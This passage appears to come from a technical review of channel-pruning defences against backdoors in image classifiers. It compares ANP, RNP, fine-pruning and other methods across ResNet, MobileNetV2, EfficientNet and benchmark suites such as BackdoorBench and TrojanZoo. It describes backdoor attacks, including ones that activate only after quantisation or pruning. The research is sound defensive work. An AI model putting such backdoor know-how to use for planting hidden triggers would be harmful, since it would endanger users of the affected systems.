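The totals for compact networks depend heavily on what one counts. Including the 9,340 outputs of EfficientNet-B0's squeeze-and-excitation layers would raise its total to 30,348. ANP would not normally mask these outputs, because it masks batch-normalisation parameters and these layers usually have none. Counting each depthwise channel and the channel that feeds it as a single unit, since neither is useful without the other, would lower the totals to 9,920 for MobileNetV2 and 12,048 for EfficientNet-B0.

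A channel share can therefore hide a large difference in counts. Five per cent is 240 channels in ResNet-18 and about 850 in MobileNetV2.

### ANP on four networks

Wu and Wang planted BadNets in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, then pruned each network's channels in the order set by ANP. Stopping the attack on ResNet-18 required pruning about 5% of its channels, but pruning more than 5% of MobileNetV2's channels greatly reduced its clean accuracy. A defender who chose a percentage on ResNet-18 and added a few points for safety would therefore make MobileNetV2 much less accurate on clean images.

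Mask thresholds carried over better. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave low attack success and high clean accuracy in all four networks. Wu and Wang don't say how many channels these thresholds removed from MobileNetV2, but it was probably no more than about 5%, because clean accuracy was still high and it fell sharply when more than 5% of channels were removed. That is no larger than the share ResNet-18 needed.

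The comparison isn't exactly equal, because the training and pruning settings differed. ANP failed to converge on MobileNetV2 with the usual perturbation budget of 0.4, so Wu and Wang halved it. They also trained this network for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. A smaller budget can make ANP remove fewer channels, as it did for Blended on ResNet-18, and the same threshold may then correspond to a different degree of suspicion.

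MobileNetV2's narrow layers and tiny depthwise filters are more likely than depth alone to explain why the larger budget failed, though Wu and Wang didn't test the effect of layer width or filter size. Perturbations can compound from layer to layer, but MobileNetV2 has 52 convolutions in sequence, only three more than ResNet-50, where a budget of 0.4 worked.

### RNP on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0

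*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* compares RNP and ANP on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images for the defence. The table cells for pruned networks show attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy before | After ANP | After RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 93.40% | 0.53% (91.61%) | 0.20% (92.22%) |
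| ResNet-18 | Trojan | 93.15% | 1.00% (92.37%) | 2.23% (92.56%) |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 93.10% | 0.50% (92.31%) | 0.33% (92.62%) |
| VGG-19 | BadNets | 92.63% | 3.31% (92.37%) | 0.38% (92.57%) |
| VGG-19 | Trojan | 92.67% | 2.60% (92.44%) | 2.49% (92.31%) |
| VGG-19 | Blended | 92.60% | 2.93% (92.17%) | 2.72% (92.06%) |
| MobileNetV2 | BadNets | 92.89% | 5.92% (90.48%) | 3.17% (91.67%) |
| MobileNetV2 | Trojan | 93.01% | 2.03% (90.91%) | 2.96% (90.21%) |
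| MobileNetV2 | Blended | 92.80% | 1.79% (86.71%) | 1.21% (90.26%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 76.74% | 3.12% (34.31%) | 2.79% (65.62%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Trojan | 76.48% | 3.63% (28.83%) | 1.18% (68.17%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Blended | 75.52% | 6.32% (21.43%) | 4.38% (63.77%) |

RNP lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points, close to the drop of about a point or less on the larger ResNet-18 and VGG-19. EfficientNet-B0 lost much more, 8 to 12 points with RNP and 42 to 54 with ANP. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 have very similar blocks, so inverted bottlenecks and depthwise convolutions can't fully explain the gap.

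The networks differ in their use of squeeze-and-excitation, but also in how well they had learned the task. Before pruning, EfficientNet-B0 had a clean accuracy of about 76%, roughly 16 points below the others.

The low starting accuracy may be due to image size. The standard EfficientNet-B0 is designed for images 224 pixels wide and halves the width of its feature maps five times, so a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image would shrink to a single position by the last layers. Only the central weight of a 5×5 depthwise filter would then act on the feature map, because the other 24 would fall on padding. If the experiment used the standard design, many of the weights received no training signal. Adapting the network to small images, or training it on larger ones, would show whether the pruning losses persist when the starting accuracy is normal.

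The researchers speculate instead that the "sparse neurons" of lightweight networks limit RNP's unlearning and recovery steps, making the backdoor hard to locate. If "neurons" means channels, this is wrong, because EfficientNet-B0 has more than four times as many channels as ResNet-18. The explanation makes more sense if "neurons" means weights, because RNP's unlearning step changes individual weights and a 3×3 depthwise filter has only nine. But RNP worked well on MobileNetV2, which has fewer weights per channel than EfficientNet-B0.

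ANP's losses may also be due to its settings. If the RNP paper's usual perturbation budget of 0.4 also applied to the compact networks, ANP ran with a value that had already failed on MobileNetV2 in Wu and Wang's experiments.

### Pruning by gradients

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, tested a method that, unlike RNP and ANP, gives the defender triggered copies of the clean images, on the assumption that some other technique has reconstructed the trigger. The method measures the loss on these copies with their correct labels, which is high while the backdoor works. It then scores each filter by

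score(k) = sum of |gradient| over the filter's weights / number of weights

where the gradient is how fast the loss changes with each weight. The defender removes the filter with the highest score, recomputes the scores and repeats. Pruning stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit or the loss on triggered images has stopped improving for several rounds. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the network on both the clean and the triggered images, all with correct labels.

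On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class, this defense cut the success rate of BadNets attacks from 94.76% to 7.30% on PreAct-ResNet18 and from 94.22% to 26.22% on VGG-19. It was less reliable against BPP, which still succeeded 43.55% of the time on average on PreAct-ResNet18, with a standard deviation of 30 points across runs.

Dunnett and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large only on German traffic signs. EfficientNet-B3 is a larger relative of B0, and MobileNetV3-Large combines inverted bottlenecks with squeeze-and-excitation in about half its blocks. They used BadNets, Blended, BPP and a low-frequency trigger, all at 10% poisoning, and gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 images per class. On PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19, the gradient method, ANP and FT-SAM worked consistently. On the two compact networks, all three had trouble removing the backdoors, and their results varied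 more. With 100 images per class, the gradient method was the most robust of the three on MobileNetV3-Large.

FT-SAM retrains the network without removing any channels, so poor channel ranking can't explain its difficulties on compact networks. These networks may be harder to repair by any method when clean images are scarce. The gradient method's difficulties also can't come from not knowing the trigger.

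Its score may still suit compact networks badly. Suppose the trigger's signal arrives through one of 192 incoming maps. A 1×1 filter's score averages the large gradient on that input with 191 smaller ones, while a depthwise filter on the same map is scored on the large gradient alone. The method compares filters across all layers, so it could favour depthwise filters just because they are small. Dunnett and colleagues report accuracy and attack success for the compact networks as scatter plots and give no channel counts, so readers can't check which layers lost the most.

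### BackdoorBench in 2022

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested the same two compact networks on CIFAR-10. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, they plotted attack success at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, with no defence and after each of nine defences, including fine-pruning and ANP. Without a defence, attacks succeeded more often as poisoning increased. After a defence, some attacks still grew stronger with more poisoning, while others grew stronger at first and then collapsed. The pattern sometimes depended on the network. After neural attention distillation, a defence based on fine-tuning, the success rate of BadNets peaked and then fell as poisoning increased on MobileNetV3-Large and VGG-19, but kept rising on DenseNet-161, another convolutional network.

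These curves are weak evidence about channels because they show attack success but not the clean accuracy lost by removing channels. Wu and colleagues let fine-pruning and ANP remove channels as long as clean accuracy fell by no more than 10% of its original value, but didn't report how many channels each method removed.

They also fixed ANP's perturbation budget at 0.4 for every network, arguing that a real defender has no good rule for tuning it. A fixed budget is fair for judging a defence but less suitable for studying a backdoor, given the MobileNetV2 results. Dunnett and colleagues ran ANP with BackdoorBench's default settings, so their compact-network results may have the same problem.

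### Larger backdoors, shared channels or failed pruning

If backdoors occupied a larger share of a compact network, a defender would have to remove a larger share to stop them. The only upper limit on that share, about 5%, comes from Wu and Wang's MobileNetV2 test, and it doesn't suggest a larger share than in ResNet-18. The number of channels could still be larger, since 5% of MobileNetV2 is some 850 channels. EfficientNet has no published share to compare. A larger backdoor also wouldn't explain the lost accuracy by itself, because removing channels that clean images never use doesn't reduce accuracy on those images.

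Channels that carry both the backdoor and normal features would explain the loss of clean accuracy, and no way of ranking channels could avoid that loss. RNP reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to about 3% on both compact networks, losing 1.2 points of clean accuracy on MobileNetV2 and 11.1 on EfficientNet-B0. The unavoidable loss can be no larger than that, so shared channels can have only a small effect on accuracy in MobileNetV2 but could have a large one in EfficientNet-B0.

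The evidence is clearest for failures of the pruning method. On the same BadNets task with EfficientNet-B0, ANP and RNP left almost identical attack success, but ANP's network was 31 points less accurate, so at least that much of its accuracy loss was unnecessary for removing the backdoor. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* also found that the methods had different weaknesses. Channel Lipschitz pruning lost more accuracy on EfficientNet-B3, while ANP left more attack success on MobileNetV3-Large.

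Channel Lipschitz pruning has a weakness in depthwise layers. It compares channels only by their own weights, which assumes that they share the same inputs, but each depthwise channel has a different one. Suppose one depthwise filter can magnify its input by 1 and the channel feeding it can magnify by 6, while a neighbour has factors of 3 and 1. The first path is twice as sensitive (6 against 3), but the method gives its depthwise channel the lower score. The method could still detect the sensitive channel one layer earlier, so it is unclear whether this weakness explains the poor results on EfficientNet-B3.

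EfficientNet-B0's remaining 11-point loss could come from shared channels, errors in RNP's choice of channels, or a badly trained network that tolerates little pruning of any kind, and these experiments cannot separate the three. A clean EfficientNet-B0 would help as a control. If it also lost 11 points when RNP was used to remove the same number of channels from each layer, the backdoor would not be the reason. Ranking the backdoored network's channels by trigger-activated change would then test for sharing directly, since RNP's errors would no longer affect the order.

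## Benchmark suites that run the same pruning defences across attacks and networks

When two papers disagree about how well pruning removes a backdoor, the cause may be the trigger, the network, the training or the defence's settings. Benchmark suites make the cause easier to identify because they put many attacks and defences into one codebase, fix the datasets and settings, and run every defence on every backdoored network. Their developers usually publish attack success and clean accuracy after each defence, but seldom the number of channels removed, so the results are only indirect evidence of how many channels carry a backdoor.

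### What a successful defence implies about channels

A backdoor is concentrated if a defender can disable it by removing a small share of the network's channels. A successful pruning defence is evidence of this if the attack worked well beforehand, the defender removed few channels, clean accuracy stayed high and nobody retrained the remaining weights. When the number of removed channels isn't published, Channel Lipschitz pruning comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it only deletes channels and, with u = 3, can't delete more than a tenth of any layer. ANP and RNP don't need retraining either, but they have no such limit. High clean accuracy doesn't show that they removed few channels, because a network can lose many idle channels and stay accurate.

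Fine-pruning includes retraining, so its success can be attributed to pruning only if fine-tuning alone on the same images leaves the backdoor working. Many benchmarks include fine-tuning as a separate defence, which allows this comparison.

A failed defence doesn't imply that the backdoor is spread over many channels, as the WaNet backdoor that survived ANP on Tiny ImageNet showed.

### The BackdoorBench grid and its score

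For the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%. They used four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet). They report 11,492 of the 15,360 runs in the full grid. Some combinations are impossible because a clean-label attack can't poison more than one class.

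They combine the two usual measurements into a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack success rate from 1 to 0 without lowering clean accuracy scores 1.

In one example published in 2022, Wu and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18 by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. ANP with a pruning threshold of 0.4 cut attack success from 95.03% to 1.20% and clean accuracy from 91.32% to 85.37%. These two drops give a rating of (0.9383 − 0.0595 + 1) / 2 = 0.94.

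The table applies the same formula to their other thresholds and to the input-aware attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| ANP threshold | BadNets: attack success | Rating | Input-aware: attack success | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.03% (91.32%) | – | 89.22% (90.94%) | – |
| 0.2 | 8.09% (86.93%) | 0.91 | 2.40% (90.59%) | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 2.87% (87.46%) | 0.94 | 3.93% (90.27%) | 0.92 |
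| 0.4 | 1.20% (85.37%) | 0.94 | 5.17% (89.64%) | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.43% (80.17%) | 0.92 | 7.22% (88.43%) | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.07% (70.27%) | 0.87 | 8.61% (85.79%) | 0.88 |

The rating does not reflect some differences that matter for counting channels. For BadNets, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 score almost the same, although 0.2 removes too little and 0.5 lowers accuracy by 11 points. At 0.4, BadNets gets a higher rating than the input-aware attack, even though pruning lowered accuracy by 6 points in the BadNets network and only 1.3 in the input-aware one.

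Taken at face value, the table suggests that a sample-specific trigger need not be more entangled with normal classification than a patch. At the lowest threshold, ANP nearly eliminated the input-aware backdoor and lowered accuracy by 0.35 points. It never got BadNets' success rate below 10% without lowering accuracy by almost 4 points. The pattern was the same on German traffic signs, where a threshold of 0.2 left success rates of 0.01% for the input-aware attack and 16.49% for BadNets. The slight rise in input-aware success at higher thresholds probably comes from ordinary misclassifications.

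Backdoors with larger patches were also easier to remove in this test. With a threshold of 0.3, ANP left attack success at 9.14% for a single pixel, 2.87% for a 3×3 patch and 1.34% for a 5×5 patch. But in the RNP paper, ANP did worse on a 10×10 patch than on a 3×3 one.

The rating also depends on how often the attack succeeded before the defence was applied. At 0.5% poisoning, BadNets succeeded only 50.06% of the time in BackdoorBench, so even a perfect defence could score no more than 0.75. In the RNP paper, BadNets succeeded more than 99% of the time at the same poisoning rate. Shared code makes attacks within a benchmark comparable, but an attack with the same name can be much stronger or weaker in another study.

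The rating also excludes accuracy lost to the attack itself. The SIG networks in the 2022 threshold tests had a clean accuracy of about 84.5% before pruning. If the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, as in the BadNets example, every image in the target class carried the wave, and the network may have failed to recognise that class without it.

### What BackdoorBench found

Wu and colleagues found that most defences had high ratings against BadNets, while ratings against Blended were low on all four datasets. They recommend Blended as a strong attack for testing defences.

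This seems inconsistent with the twelve-attack comparison, where RNP and ANP both removed fewer channels for Blended than for any other attack. The trigger images differ, however. BackdoorBench defaults to the Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% opacity, whereas the low counts come from random pixels, which may be easier to detect. Most of the 16 defences also don't prune, so resistance to fine-tuning or data filtering lowers Blended's ratings but isn't evidence about its channels. In the 2022 results, Blended succeeded 99.62% of the time at 5% poisoning, compared with 88.74% for BadNets, so a weak starting attack isn't the reason.

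ANP rated highly on the three datasets with small images but much lower on Tiny ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it needs improvement for larger images. However, the cause may be the network's low accuracy on this dataset rather than image size. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and an ordinary PreAct-ResNet18 classified only 57.81% of its images correctly, compared with 93.65% on CIFAR-10. ANP relies on errors on clean images, which may be harder to interpret when the network already makes so many. Zheng and colleagues' success with other pruning methods on Tiny ImageNet also suggests that ANP ranks the channels poorly, rather than that the backdoors occupy more of them.

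After Lipschitz pruning, attack success generally rose with the poisoning rate, while ANP worked well at all five rates for most attacks. If heavier poisoning simply made backdoors occupy more channels, both methods would probably struggle.

Under both fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, the success of some attacks rose with the poisoning rate and then fell, as it did on the compact networks. Wu and colleagues trace this to how much the retraining changes the network. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the channels' activations much more. A defender who saw only the fine-pruning results might have credited the pruning for the drop in attack success.

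These trends don't seem to be due to chance in a single training run. In 2022, Wu and colleagues repeated the PreAct-ResNet18 tests with five random seeds and found small variations, except in two defences that don't rank channels the way ANP and fine-pruning do. Results vary more with the defences' settings. In the 2024 tests, the pruning threshold greatly affected both attack success and accuracy for ANP, Lipschitz pruning and the entropy method.

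### Do attacks rank in the same order on ResNet and VGG?

If the difficulty of pruning a backdoor depended mainly on its trigger, attacks should rank in roughly the same order on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The BackdoorBench papers don't show whether they do. They present the 2024 ratings as a heat map, and the individual VGG results are on the online leaderboard. Their analysis discusses ANP, Lipschitz pruning and fine-pruning but not RNP, although RNP is in the codebase.

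In 2022, Wu and colleagues reported that their general conclusions from PreAct-ResNet18 also held on VGG-19. Of the four pruning methods, that comparison included only fine-pruning, the one whose results depend most on retraining. It left out ANP because their VGG-19 had no batch normalisation, and Lipschitz pruning and RNP had not yet been added to the benchmark.

The RNP paper reports results for both ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but only for three attacks. The attack success rates after pruning are all below 3.4%, and the gaps between attacks are too small to support a ranking. The measured order also differs between the networks. After ANP, the order from easiest to hardest to remove was Blended, BadNets, Trojan on ResNet-18 and Trojan, Blended, BadNets on VGG-19. After RNP, BadNets was easiest on both networks, but Blended and Trojan swapped places. The BackdoorBench activation ratios can't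 be used to rank the attacks either, because they don't measure how well pruning works.

### Why some pruning methods don't transfer to ConvNeXt

ANP and the two methods that Zheng and colleagues based on pre-activations all take information from batch-normalisation layers. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation instead. For a channel k with output h, the two operations are

batch normalisation: γₖ × (h − μ̃ₖ) / σ̃ₖ + βₖ

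layer normalisation: γₖ × (h − μ(x)) / σ(x) + βₖ

In the first, μ̃ₖ and σ̃ₖ are the channel's stored mean and standard deviation. In the second, the network computes μ(x) and σ(x) for each image x, across all the channels at one position.

The batch-normalisation mismatch method compares a layer's stored statistics with those of clean images, so it can't be used on layer normalisation, which stores none. The entropy method in principle depends less on the layer type, because a defender with the poisoned data could measure the distribution of any channel's output.

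ANP can in principle also act on ordinary weights, but the usual code perturbs and masks γₖ and βₖ. BackdoorBench's developers cite advice from ANP's author that the method isn't suitable for networks without batch normalisation. Masks on ConvNeXt's layer-normalisation parameters would cover only about one in six of each block's channels, because the block normalises the output of its depthwise convolution but not that of the next layer, which is four times as wide.

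A poor ANP result on ConvNeXt would be hard to interpret. Lipschitz pruning doesn't need stored statistics, but it is weak in depthwise layers, which both ConvNeXt and the compact networks use.

### Fine-tuning and TrojanZoo

*TROJANZOO* (2020), by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, tested eight attacks and twelve defences, averaging results over ten backdoored networks for each attack and setting. Fine-pruning worked against most attacks and changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. The exceptions were the latent backdoor, which trains the network to give triggered images the same internal representation as the target class, and IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together. Fine-pruning also retrains the network, so its success may not be evidence about which neurons carried the backdoor.

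Pang and colleagues explain that these two attacks are immune to pruning because they optimise over all neurons, while some other attacks tie the trigger to selected ones. This explanation relies on how concentrated the backdoor is, but the attacks differ in the same way in their fine-tuning test, where the user retrains the whole network without pruning.

| Attack | Success before | Success after fine-tuning |
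|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% |
| Trojan | 91.5% | 27.1% |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 12.4% |
| Latent backdoor | 100% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100% | 88.7% |

The latent backdoor and IMC may survive fine-pruning because they survive retraining, regardless of how many neurons they use. The neuron-based explanation could still be right, but testing it would require pruning without retraining.

TrojanZoo also includes a more direct measurement, the neuron-separation ratio. It takes the k neurons most active on clean images and the k most active on triggered ones, both in the layer before the classifier, and computes

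ratio = 1 − (number in both sets) / (number in either set)

If k is 50 and the sets share 25 neurons, the ratio is 1 − 25/75 = 0.67. A high ratio means that triggered images activate different neurons from clean ones, which is relevant to whether the backdoor uses the same channels as clean images. The ratio doesn't measure how many neurons carry the backdoor, because the researcher chooses k.

In TrojanZoo, attacks were generally most effective on ResNet, then DenseNet, then VGG. Pang and colleagues suggest that skip connections help the trigger's signal spread. BackdoorBench found the opposite for BadNets, which was especially strong on VGG. TrojanZoo's default patch was 20% opaque, while BackdoorBench's was solid white, so a network's vulnerability may depend on how visible the patch is.

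### BadNets, WaNet and SSBA on four networks

In a 2023 study of trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks from four convolutional families (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 with batch normalisation and ResNet-152). For the fine-pruning tests, they took the most successful version of each attack on CIFAR-10, pruned different shares of the neurons, and retrained each network for a tenth of the original number of epochs.

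Retraining alone, with no pruning, cut the success rates of WaNet and SSBA to about 10%. A clean network would score roughly the same, because the researchers measured success over all test images. Fine-pruning also weakened BadNets easily, but its success rate came close to zero only after they pruned 90% of the neurons.

The researchers removed no channels from the WaNet and SSBA networks, so this result doesn't show that those attacks use fewer channels than BadNets. They also started from networks trained on ImageNet and froze the convolutional filters, so in most of these networks only the final layer and the batch-normalisation parameters could learn the trigger. Brief retraining could plausibly overwrite such a backdoor. Even before the defence, WaNet had a success rate of at most 59%, compared with 90% for SSBA and 99% for BadNets.

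The BadNets result isn't evidence of a concentrated backdoor either, because removing 90% of the neurons would disable many backdoors. Abad and colleagues also describe fine-pruning as removing the most active neurons first, whereas Liu and colleagues designed it to remove the least active first. If Abad and colleagues' code followed their description, their curves aren't comparable with other fine-pruning results.

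Still, the collapse after retraining alone is compatible with the earlier results, in which both triggers survived last-layer pruning without retraining.

### Harder datasets

Most published channel counts come from CIFAR-10, and a 2025 evaluation by Abad and colleagues gives reason to doubt that those counts carry over to realistic images. Of the 183 defence papers they reviewed, more than 73% used MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet set. They then ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16.

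On MNIST, the best defence kept clean accuracy near 99% with attack success below 10%. On CIFAR-100, neural attention distillation did best overall, leaving attack success at about 25% on the convolutional networks. On ImageNet, only Metasift worked, with at most 1% attack success and 66% to 80% clean accuracy. The other defences left the backdoor active or reduced clean accuracy to almost zero.

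Metasift selects clean images before training, so it doesn't have to find the backdoor inside the network. None of the 15 defences is a dedicated channel-pruning method, so their failures on ImageNet don't imply that backdoors there use more channels. But these failures make it risky to assume that a method tuned on CIFAR-10 will rank channels well on ImageNet.

### Logit-margin pruning

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with fine-pruning, RNP and other defences, using backdoors planted in networks already trained on clean data. The table shows the attack success remaining after fine-pruning and RNP, with lost accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

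| Attack | Fine-pruning, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | RNP, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Fine-pruning, ResNet-34 on ImageNet | RNP, ResNet-34 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.04% (0.7) | 0.76% (3.8) | 5.64% (7.7) | 1.18% (3.1) |
| Trojan | 3.43% (5.9) | 3.04% (3.1) | 9.91% (8.2) | 0.73% (3.6) |
| Blended | 9.39% (1.1) | 1.16% (2.6) | 21.45% (8.2) | 2.82% (5.4) |
| Label-consistent | 8.17% (7.1) | 3.47% (1.7) | 14.45% (10.6) | 1.73% (4.1) |
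| SIG | 8.21% (14.8) | 0.59% (3.2) | 10.27% (1.5) | 2.09% (0.3) |
| WaNet | 1.42% (7.4) | 0.61% (1.8) | 9.36% (3.7) | 0.45% (4.6) |
| LIRA | 17.53% (1.0) | 0.87% (2.0) | 11.00% (4.9) | 0.73% (gained 0.6) |
| Input-aware | 69.58% (2.6) | 11.64% (2.4) | – | – |
| DFST | 100% (16.1) | 99.86% (2.6) | – | – |

The seven attacks tested on both networks can be compared in 21 pairs. After fine-pruning, the attacks in 16 pairs ranked in the same order on both networks, compared with only 11 pairs after RNP. RNP left all seven attacks below 4%, so their order reflects very small differences. The networks were also trained on different images, and both are ResNets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture or replace the missing comparison with VGG.

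RNP's results varied more with who ran the test than with the network. After RNP, DFST's attack success rate was 99.86% here but 4.61% in RNP's original test on the same architecture and dataset. LIRA's was 0.87% here, 13.51% in the original test and 90.98% in Iwahana and colleagues' re-run. Stopping the pruning too early can't easily explain the DFST result, because RNP reduced clean accuracy more here than in the original test.

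Yang and colleagues also ran the method from *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, which removed 30 channels from every network in its original paper. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of every attack except DFST to below 5%, including WaNet (0.66%) and LIRA (0.76%). If they kept the 30-channel setting and didn't retrain the networks, removing 0.6% of ResNet-18's channels is enough to defend against triggers that change with the image as well as patches.

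Their own method, logit-margin repulsion, first makes the network unlearn its clean task, much as RNP does, and takes the class it then favours as the attacker's target. Next it retrains the network on clean images so that the target's score, or logit, stays at least 3 below the highest other score whenever the image belongs to another class. Finally, it prunes inputs to the last linear layer, choosing those with the largest values of

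score(j) = |new weight from input j to the target class − old weight|

and fine-tunes the rest. In a ResNet, each of these inputs is the average of one channel in the final block's output. Pruning it also blocks signals from the skip connection, which ordinary last-layer pruning can miss.

The method reduced average attack success to 0.53% on CIFAR-10 and 0.68% on ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by about half a point or less. Most of the effect probably comes from retraining. In a BadNets test on ResNet-18, attack success was 92.70% with the usual training loss and 0.69% with the full set of new losses. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the figures were 93.09% and 0.91%. These results don't add to the channel counts, because a transformer's final inputs aren't convolutional channels and Yang and colleagues don't report how many inputs they pruned in either network.

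They tested VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 only on backdoors that stay inactive until someone rounds the network's weights to 8 bits. A related attack on ResNet-18 is activated by pruning instead. Its trigger worked 0.40% of the time before pruning and 99.99% of the time after standard compression removed half the network.
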